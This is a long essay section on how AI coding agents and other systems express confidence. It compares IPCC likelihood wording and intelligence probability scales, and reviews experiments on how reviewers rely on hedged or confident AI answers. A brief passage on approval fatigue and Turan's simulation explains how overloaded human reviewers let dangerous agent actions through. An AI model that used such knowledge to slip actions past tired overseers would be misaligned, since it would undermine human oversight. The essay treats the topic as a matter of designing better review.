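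The finding about attention is more relevant to a coding agent than the finding about consensus, because an agent has no panel of scientists to disagree with. "This migration is unlikely to delete user data" draws the reviewer's attention to reasons the data is safe, while "there is a small chance, about 10%, that this migration deletes user data" draws it to how the deletion could happen. Juanchich and colleagues cite an earlier computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when a landslide was "unlikely" than when it had "a small probability". The "small chance" wording is better when the harm is large enough to justify a check, but it may cause needless work when the reviewer can safely ignore the risk. In the experiment, a plain number had almost the same effect as the positive phrase, so an agent that writes "10%" should expect the reviewer to think about what could go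 wrong.

### Authors who use the scales differently

The people who write IPCC reports also disagree about what the terms mean. In 2018, Kause and colleagues surveyed experts contributing to the sixth assessment cycle. They asked the experts for the range of probabilities that best represented phrases such as "likely, high confidence", and counted an answer as correct if the whole range fell inside the official range.

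For "likely", 50% of the answers were correct when the phrase included "high confidence" and 18% when it included "medium confidence". For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. Among experts who named a single discipline, 29% got none of the eight questions right. The test is strict, since an answer of 60–80% for "likely" counts as wrong even though the boundaries are fuzzy according to the note. Many of the experts may also have been new to the IPCC, and participation was voluntary.

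The drop between "high" and "medium" confidence is more informative than the low scores. The official range for "likely" is 66–100% whatever the confidence level, yet with "medium confidence" the experts gave wider ranges that lay closer to 50%. They used the confidence rating to discount the likelihood rating. If IPCC authors have already lowered a probability because the evidence is thin, readers who discount it again are counting the same weakness twice.

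Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, studied how IPCC authors applied the scales in three special reports. According to Kause and colleagues' summary of his interviews, some authors thought confidence and likelihood were interchangeable, while others treated confidence as a separate judgment of the likelihood estimate's quality. The interviewees asked for clearer guidance. One expert in the Kause survey reported only evidence and agreement, on the grounds that no single level could represent both.

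Part of the trouble is that the note leaves the combining to judgment. The preprint *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* argues that confidence levels often come from expert opinion when they should come from a repeatable process. It proposes basing them on systematic reviews, in which researchers search for and grade all the studies on a question by fixed rules.

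Politics also affects the wording. Governments approve each report's summary sentence by sentence, and *Uncertainty* describes how delegates at the 2021 meeting used the official vocabulary in their arguments. Saudi Arabia objected to "dominant" because it was not a term on the scale. Germany asked why the authors wrote that land was "virtually certain" to keep warming more than the ocean, instead of stating it as a fact. The authors replied that natural variation could hide the difference for a while.

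### What the probabilities themselves mean

Even if every author and reader used the table correctly, it would still be unclear what kind of probability its numbers are. Dethier shows that the IPCC takes them from two schools of statistics that define probability differently. Classical statistics produces confidence intervals. Over many uses, a method for making 90% confidence intervals will produce intervals that contain the true value 90% of the time, but this doesn't mean that any particular interval has a 90% chance of containing it. Bayesian statistics does give the probability that a particular interval contains the true value, but it requires an assumption about which values were plausible before the data came in.

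The IPCC sometimes merges the two. For the warming that people had caused by 2010–2019, its sixth assessment used three studies, at least one Bayesian and at least one classical, with 90% intervals of 0.89–1.17°C, 0.92–1.30°C and 0.94–1.22°C. The IPCC took the smallest range, in tenths of a degree, that covered all three, 0.8–1.3°C, and called it "likely". Each study alone would have supported "very likely" for its own interval, so the IPCC presumably chose the weaker word to allow for errors that the studies share.

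Dethier concludes that an IPCC likelihood is best understood as a score for how well a claim fits the evidence, according to the best method available. This lets IPCC authors compare studies that use different methods, but he admits that it also makes the practical implications harder to judge. The rule for when to check a proposal depends on the proposal's actual chance of being right, and a score of fit may not be close to that chance.

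An AI system's stated confidence is ambiguous in the same way, because it can come from token probabilities, agreement between repeated answers, or past results. Of these, only a past success rate is a frequency that a reviewer can use directly in the cost calculation, and even then the reviewer has to assume that the new patch resembles the old ones.

The IPCC used the 2010 note for its fifth and sixth assessments. The seventh began in July 2023, and the last of its main reports is due by late 2029, according to the IPCC. No revised note for the seventh assessment seems to have appeared by October 2026, though that assessment's authors may still receive one.

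### Other official scales

Intelligence agencies have their own scales, and the same word covers a different range in each. "Likely" means 66–100% to the IPCC, 55–80% in the American directive ICD 203 and 55–75% on the British government's probability yardstick. A patch with a 60% chance of working would be "likely" on the American and British scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. With an 85% chance, it would be "likely" on the IPCC's scale, "very likely" on the American one and "highly likely" on the British one.

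An AI model's training data probably includes all three scales, along with a great deal of ordinary writing that follows none of them. When a model writes "likely" without naming a scale, the reviewer therefore can't tell which range applies. Instructing the model to "use calibrated language" doesn't help unless the instruction names a scale.

The ranges on the intelligence scales don't nest inside one another. Each term on the American scale begins where the one below it ends, as Budescu recommends. The British scale leaves gaps between terms, such as the one between 75 and 80%. These gaps discourage analysts from arguing over a point or two, but leave them without a term for 77%.

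By coincidence, the American scale has boundaries at 20% and 95%, the two thresholds in the running example. A reviewer in that example could reject anything "very unlikely" to work, merge anything "almost certain" to work (95–99%) and check everything in between. Each term would settle the decision because none contains a threshold. But if a wrong patch costs 10 units, the upper threshold is 90%, which falls inside "very likely", so that term no longer settles the decision. A fixed set of words can suit some decisions, but an agent whose patches range from spelling corrections to database changes also needs numbers.

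### What AI agents could borrow

The IPCC's experience most strongly supports printing numbers beside the words. This improved readers' interpretations of all four terms in the 2014 study, and the benefit appeared across countries and languages. An AI agent can produce a number as easily as a word. Its ranges need to be narrower than most of the IPCC's, because "likely (66–100%)" is too broad for a reviewer to decide whether to check the claim.

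The separate rating of evidence is harder to copy. The expert survey suggests that a second rating on a similar scale will change how readers interpret the first, so a reviewer who reads "85% likely, medium confidence" may treat it as 75%. The traceable account is the better model. An agent could write: "There is an 85% chance that the reported fault is gone. I could reproduce it before the change but not afterwards. I have not tested this on Windows." The reviewer gets one probability and the evidence behind it, and learns that a Windows test is worth running. The claim-by-claim method of King and colleagues produces something similar.

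The IPCC's use of agreement doesn't carry over well to AI proposals. Its note treats evidence as most robust when several independent lines of research support the same conclusion. Ten matching answers from one model don't meet that standard, because they can share a mistake. A test run, a check of the library's documentation and a user's report would come much closer.

The note's advice on group discussion may be more useful. It warns that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggests that each author write down a personal estimate before the discussion starts. A second AI model reviewing a patch could likewise give its own probability before it sees the first model's. This wouldn't remove blind spots that the two models share, but it would stop the second from copying the first's number.

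Agents could also follow the IPCC in reporting unlikely but very harmful outcomes separately. The climate-sensitivity finding has a separate statement about values above 6°C because those would do the most damage. Suppose a database change has a 97% chance of working, a 2% chance of failing harmlessly and a 1% chance of destroying records worth 2,000 units. "97% likely to work" clears the 95% threshold in the running example. But the reviewer also needs to see the 1% risk, because it alone carries an expected loss of 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 units, twenty times the price of a check.

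The IPCC reserves plain statements of fact for findings with overwhelming evidence. An agent could reserve them for what it has observed, such as "all 214 existing tests passed", and attach a probability to what it infers, such as "this fixes the crash".

### Where the comparison breaks down

The two differ most in speed. The IPCC appointed 664 authors for its seventh assessment, and they will spend years on their reports. Many of their findings concern the year 2100, so nobody can yet check whether claims labelled "likely" come true at least 66% of the time. The IPCC's scale has no record of outcomes to support it, and is "calibrated" only in the sense that each word has a published range.

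A coding agent can build such a record quickly. If it labels 100 patches "90%" and the tests run the same day, the share that pass will normally be within 6 percentage points of the agent's true rate, which is close enough to distinguish an agent that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 75%. Learning whether maintainers are still happy with the patches six months later takes far longer, but is still fast by the standards of climate science.

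A developer could therefore reverse the IPCC's procedure, which fixes a range for each word and asks authors to choose the word that fits. The developer would let the agent write as it normally does, count how often the patches it calls "likely" succeed, and print the result beside the word: "likely (142 of the last 200 passed the existing tests)". The reviewer would then see a 71% success rate, whatever the agent meant by "likely". As with any recalibration, the count has to be recent and come from similar work.

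Reviewers, too, differ from the IPCC's readers. Participants in the 2014 study read eight sentences and never learned whether their interpretations were correct. Someone who reviews the same agent's patches every day sees which ones fail, and may learn how often its "likely" proves correct without consulting a table. This learning would be slow for the extreme terms. If 3% of "almost certain" patches fail, a reviewer who merges 20 of them has a 54% chance (0.97²⁰) of seeing no failures, and could easily conclude that the phrase means 100%.

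## Experiments with reviewers who see an AI's confidence

A reviewer who correctly reads "likely" as 70% still has to accept, check or reject the proposal. Researchers have studied this kind of choice in several experiments. An AI's wording can strongly affect how much people trust an answer, but their trust often depends little on whether the answer is right. Even people who rightly doubt an answer don't always make a better decision.

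### How much of a model's doubt reaches the reader

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's internal confidence reaches people who see only its answer and explanation. They recruited 301 native English speakers in the United States, who each read 40 answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions.

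For the exam questions, the internal signal was the token probability of the letter the model chose. For the trivia questions, it came from Kadavath and colleagues' method of asking the model whether its own answer was true. Participants saw neither signal. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations.

| Model and questions | AUROC of the internal signal | AUROC of the readers |
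|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, exam | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The readers were only slightly better than chance at telling good answers from bad, about the same as GPT-5.2-Codex when it rated finished patches. On the exam questions, they also gave high probabilities to many wrong answers.

The researchers chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly from low to high, so participants saw far more low-confidence answers than they would in ordinary use. The models got only 50 to 63% of the questions right. The AUROC figures could be quite different for a more typical mix of questions.

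The way models write explanations may be part of the problem. In the exam experiments, each model chose an answer, then explained it in response to a second request. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that once a model has committed to an answer, it writes whatever makes that answer look right. Preference training may add to this, because people like long, detailed explanations. A coding agent that summarises its own finished patch is similarly explaining choices it has already made.

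In the second experiment, 179 other people read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, the shorter ones had a median of 24 to 34, and the shortest were a bare statement of about nine words. For all three models, each step down in stated certainty lowered the readers' confidence. Longer explanations raised it but did not help readers pick out the right answers. The average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that could be due to chance. Both figures are low partly because the researchers varied the wording without regard to how sure the model was.

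### Better judgments of the model, but no better answers

Steyvers and colleagues then reanalyzed their second experiment to see what would happen if the wording followed the model's internal confidence. They kept only the judgments where the wording happened to match that confidence. For example, they dropped judgments from participants who had read "I am sure" about an answer in which the model had little confidence.

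In the selected data, readers were better calibrated than readers of the default explanations, and they discriminated better between correct and incorrect answers for all three models. The data favoured an improvement in discrimination over no improvement by more than 100 to 1 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and by about 6 to 1 for PaLM 2. A system that always matched its wording to its confidence might help readers more, because the hedges in the experiment mostly didn't reflect the model's confidence, so participants had no chance to learn that the wording was informative.

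However, judging the model better did not help people answer better, because they could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know the right one. On the exam questions, participants also chose their own answer after seeing the model's. With GPT-3.5, they were right 51% of the time and the model 52%. With PaLM 2, they were right 45% of the time and the model 47%. They kept the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Selecting the matched explanations did not change these results.

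*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the same obstacle in an earlier study, where decisions did not improve because people also struggled with the cases in which the AI had low confidence.

This result is less discouraging for code review than it looks, because a maintainer with doubts about a patch can reject it or run a test without knowing how to write a better patch. Participants who doubted an exam answer could only replace it with another.

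The models are also old, and newer ones may write explanations that give away more of their doubt, or less.

### Hedges and the choice to rely

People respond much more usefully to hedges when they have a safe alternative. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) built a game in which an imaginary AI agent called Marvin answered questions about obscure capital cities. For each question, players could rely on Marvin or say they would look the answer up later.

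In one version, 25 people saw only the opening words of each answer, such as "I'm certain it's". They relied on the answer nearly 90% of the time when the opening was confident and chose to look it up about 90% of the time when the opening was hedged. They relied on answers with plain openings, such as "the answer is", almost as often as on those with confident ones.

Three more groups of 25 players played 50 rounds each, this time with complete answers and feedback. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. In one group, Marvin was confident whenever it was right and hedged whenever it was wrong. Its wording therefore had an AUROC of 1, far above that of any coding agent, and players made the right choice 97% of the time.

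In another group, Marvin stated five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds. Players relied on 81% of its confident answers in those rounds, although only 66% were right. This was sensible under the game's scoring, though Zhou and colleagues call it overreliance. Relying on an answer with a 66% chance of being right earns 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32 points on average, while looking it up earns zero, so a player who couldn't tell the right answers from the wrong ones should have relied on all of them.

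Players recovered less well from five early errors stated with confidence than from five early correct answers that were needlessly hedged. In the other 30 rounds, when Marvin's wording was reliable again, players who had seen the confident errors made the right choice 86% of the time, compared with 98% for those who had seen the needless hedges. That is three to four extra mistakes in 30 rounds. All these scores are probably higher than the average person's would be, because the researchers removed the lowest-scoring fifth of players to exclude people who weren't trying.

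Hedges may also work better in the first person. According to a summary in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), Kim and colleagues (2024) found that "I'm not sure, but…" made people less likely to rely on the model when it was wrong, while "there is an uncertainty, but…" was less effective. The first-person hedge may sound like a speaker admitting doubt, and the impersonal one like a standard disclaimer.

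Hedging is more useful when it makes people warier of wrong answers specifically than when it makes them warier of every answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* reports an earlier finding that hedging lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. It also cites Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that people's acceptance depended more on the accuracy they had observed than on the confidence the AI stated. A reviewer who has seen an agent fail repeatedly will therefore probably give little weight to its stated confidence of 90%.

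An AI's certainty can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people rated their confidence in their decisions on a seven-point scale. Ratings averaged about 5.9 when the AI's certainty was high and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was low. With other effects set aside, the AI's certainty accounted for 12% of the variation in ratings, and whether its advice was correct accounted for 3%. Explanations made no difference to the ratings.

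### Numbers and words in AI advice

Most of these experiments expressed the AI's confidence in words, but early overconfidence seems to do similar harm when the AI gives numbers. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dhuliawala and colleagues in which people who saw a model's confidence as a number also found it hard to recover from an overconfident model.

People might treat "likely" and "70%" differently because they read the word as a different number, or because they dislike vagueness even when they read it correctly. This makes the two forms hard to compare directly. *Words or Numbers?* (2025) separates these explanations in an online experiment with British participants, based on a classic design for studying how people value gambles with unclear odds. Its hypothesis is that people value an uncertain option less when it is described in words, even if they translate the words correctly.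 If the same is true of AI proposals, a reviewer who knows that an agent's "likely" means 70% would still be warier of a "likely" patch than of a "70%" one, and publishing a table of definitions would not be enough to remove that extra wariness.

### Where to put the uncertainty

One confidence figure for a long answer doesn't show which part is doubtful. Villavicencio and colleagues tested three ways of displaying uncertainty on 192 people with no medical job, who answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o-mini. The model was right on four questions and wrong on four. Everyone read the same text, but only three of the four groups saw uncertainty marks:

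- Word marks shaded each word in a deeper red the lower its token probability.
- Step marks laid out the model's supporting and opposing arguments as a diagram, with a percentage on each.
- A whole-answer mark showed one percentage as a bar.

Participants could click the links in the answer or search the web before they decided.

| Marks | Agreed with the AI overall | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Own final answer right |
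|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Word | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |
| Step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |

The word marks made people agree with the model more often, with an odds ratio of 1.62. But agreement rose by about 6 points for both right and wrong answers, so the marks didn't help people tell them apart. One possible reason is that most words in an answer have a high token probability even when the answer is wrong, so the display looks reassuring. Token probability can be high for a false fact, and it can be low just because two synonyms both fit. Some participants liked the shading as a guide to what to check, but opinions were divided.

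The step marks reduced outside checking. People who saw them clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for people who saw no marks (odds ratio 0.42), and searched the web on 25% instead of 34% (odds ratio 0.81). Villavicencio and colleagues present this as a shift away from independent fact-checking, but the searches people skipped seem to have been mostly the ones they needed least. With step marks, people searched on 34% of the questions that the model got wrong and only 16% of those it got right, whereas people without marks showed no significant difference between the two.

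Step marks also lowered people's confidence in their own answers by 0.40 standard deviations, and the whole-answer mark lowered it by 0.23. None of the displays significantly changed how often people were right.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of where the marks go, because the displays also used different signals and graphics. The word marks came from token probabilities, while the others came from percentages the model wrote. The rise in agreement only just reached statistical significance and was one of about a dozen outcomes. The model was also often overconfident when it was wrong, and no display can point to an error if the underlying numbers show high confidence in it.

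### Inspecting an agent's code

Reviewers usually get an agent's finished work and must find any faults themselves. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each complete six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it had a defect that made the provided checks fail. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, meaning that the code broke a written requirement but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

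Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results. They were almost as confident in the final code when they missed the defect as when they fixed it. In the first round of three tasks, their confidence averaged 4.30 out of 5 when they fixed the defect and 4.12 when they missed it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect.

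People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Some of that extra time must have gone into the repair, so the figures don't prove that slower checking finds more defects.

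An ordinary check can miss a bug. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example did not reveal the bug, and neither did a test with a cancelled charge. A test with a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed it, because the balance should have been zero.

The share of silent defects that people fixed rose with programming skill, from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, while experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. These shares can go into the earlier formulas for a check that misses errors, along with the costs from the running example.

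| Reviewer | Silent defects fixed | Reject below | Accept unchecked above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 17% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Intermediate | 39% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Advanced | 57% | 0.71 | 0.91 |

With these costs, it isn't worth having a beginner check a patch at any level of confidence, and even an advanced programmer should check only patches with confidence between 71% and 91%. These figures are rough, because the study had only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and defects that pass the tests are harder to find than most. Still, a reviewer who often misses errors gains less from careful reading and more from a better test.

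Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions turned out. They did not make extra checks more often, but they got better at recognising what the results meant. Their confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09.

### How many proposals one person can review

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that showing reviewers everything, in the hope that they will miss fewer defects, can backfire. In their review of earlier research, they describe "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one agent request after another stop paying close attention. They also cite evidence that even experienced developers assume code is correct once it passes its unit tests.

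Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated an agent whose riskier actions go to a person for approval. The simulated reviewer was perfect at first but began making mistakes after a certain number of reviews. Sending every action to this reviewer let more dangerous actions through than sending most of them. Turan tested no human reviewers, and the result follows from the assumption that people tire in this way. It is still useful for correcting the calculation of whether a check is worthwhile, which treats each check as separate from the last. When a reviewer is tired, an extra check takes time and also lowers the share of errors that later checks will find.

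Dissanayake and colleagues found tentative evidence that attention fades quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after the failure, but in only 1 of 11 when one task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and participants were no more successful overall after a visible failure than before one, so the finding needs a larger study. If a larger study confirms it, a run of good patches may leave a reviewer poorly prepared for the next bad one.

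### When the reviewer is a model

A model that reviews proposals may mark them down for honestly stating uncertainty. Zhou and colleagues used a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project to score answers to 183 capital-city questions in about 30 different phrasings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, confident phrasings 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

The reward model scored a plain answer higher than one with "I'm certain it's", so it was not simply rewarding certainty. A penalty for extra words could explain that result, but it can't easily explain why hedges scored so much lower than confident phrases, which also add words.

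This is weak evidence about today's reviewing models, because the reward model was small, dates from 2023 or earlier, and was built to help train chatbots rather than to find faults in patches. But if a reviewing model has the same bias, it will reject good patches more often from an agent that states its doubts than from one that doesn't. A developer can test for this bias by submitting the same patch with and without a hedge and comparing the verdicts.

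### When users check in real conversations

Outside experiments, hedges are only weakly associated with whether users check an answer. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed about 369,000 exchanges in which an assistant made a claim or recommendation and the user replied. A language model sorted the replies. In 29% of them, users asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, they carried on.

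When the assistant's response contained uncertain language, the ratio of checking to carrying on in users' replies was 10% higher, and the ratio of disputing to carrying on was 4% higher. When the response suggested checking, these ratios were 23% and 24% higher. The comparisons account for the topic, the length of the response and the model, but they can't show that the wording caused the replies, because an assistant may hedge most on the questions that users already doubt.

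The pattern was clearer in technical help, the closest of these topics to code review. Uncertain language there was associated with 8% more checking and 14% less disputing, relative to carrying on. Perhaps a user who reads "this may be a version problem" is more inclined to ask how to check than to argue.

Hedges and other features of the response did not explain most of the variation in how users reacted. They predicted the user's next move with an average AUROC of only 0.55, slightly worse than the 0.59 for the topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation. In the most sceptical tenth of longer conversations, users checked or disputed at least 71% of the responses.

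Biswas and Lin could see only what users wrote in the chat. A programmer who ran the suggested code, found that it worked and asked the next question would count as having carried on without checking. Their data therefore probably undercount checks most in technical work, where people can test an answer without asking the assistant about it.

### Why the results conflict

Hedges led to nearly perfect decisions in Zhou's game, did not make answers more accurate in Steyvers's experiments, and were only weakly linked to checking in real conversations. These results probably differed largely because people had different options when they doubted an answer. Zhou's players could always look the answer up without penalty. Steyvers's participants had to rely on their own knowledge, which was usually worse than the model's. The people answering medical questions could search the web, but searching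 didn't always resolve their doubts. One of them reported checking carefully online and being very confident, but got half the answers right.

The experiments also gave people very different amounts of other information. In the simplest version of Zhou's game, players saw only the opening words. Steyvers's participants read whole explanations, and the length of those explanations influenced them. A maintainer sees the code, the test results and the agent's record, so a hedge on a patch will probably have less influence than it had in the game.

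The findings on expertise also conflict. More skilled programmers found more defects, but Steyvers's participants who rated themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at spotting the model's errors in it. Few could have been real experts, since the typical participant expected to get only 30 to 45% of the exam questions right, and guessing would give 25%. They also had no way to test an answer, while a programmer can run the code.

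The programmers' most common problem was not knowing where to look. In 29 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect, they made no extra check or only a general one, such as running the supplied example again. In just five, they produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. An agent that wrote "I have not tested refunds" would have pointed them to the right test. Dissanayake and colleagues did not try this kind of statement, but it seems more likely to help than a lower confidence percentage for the whole patch.
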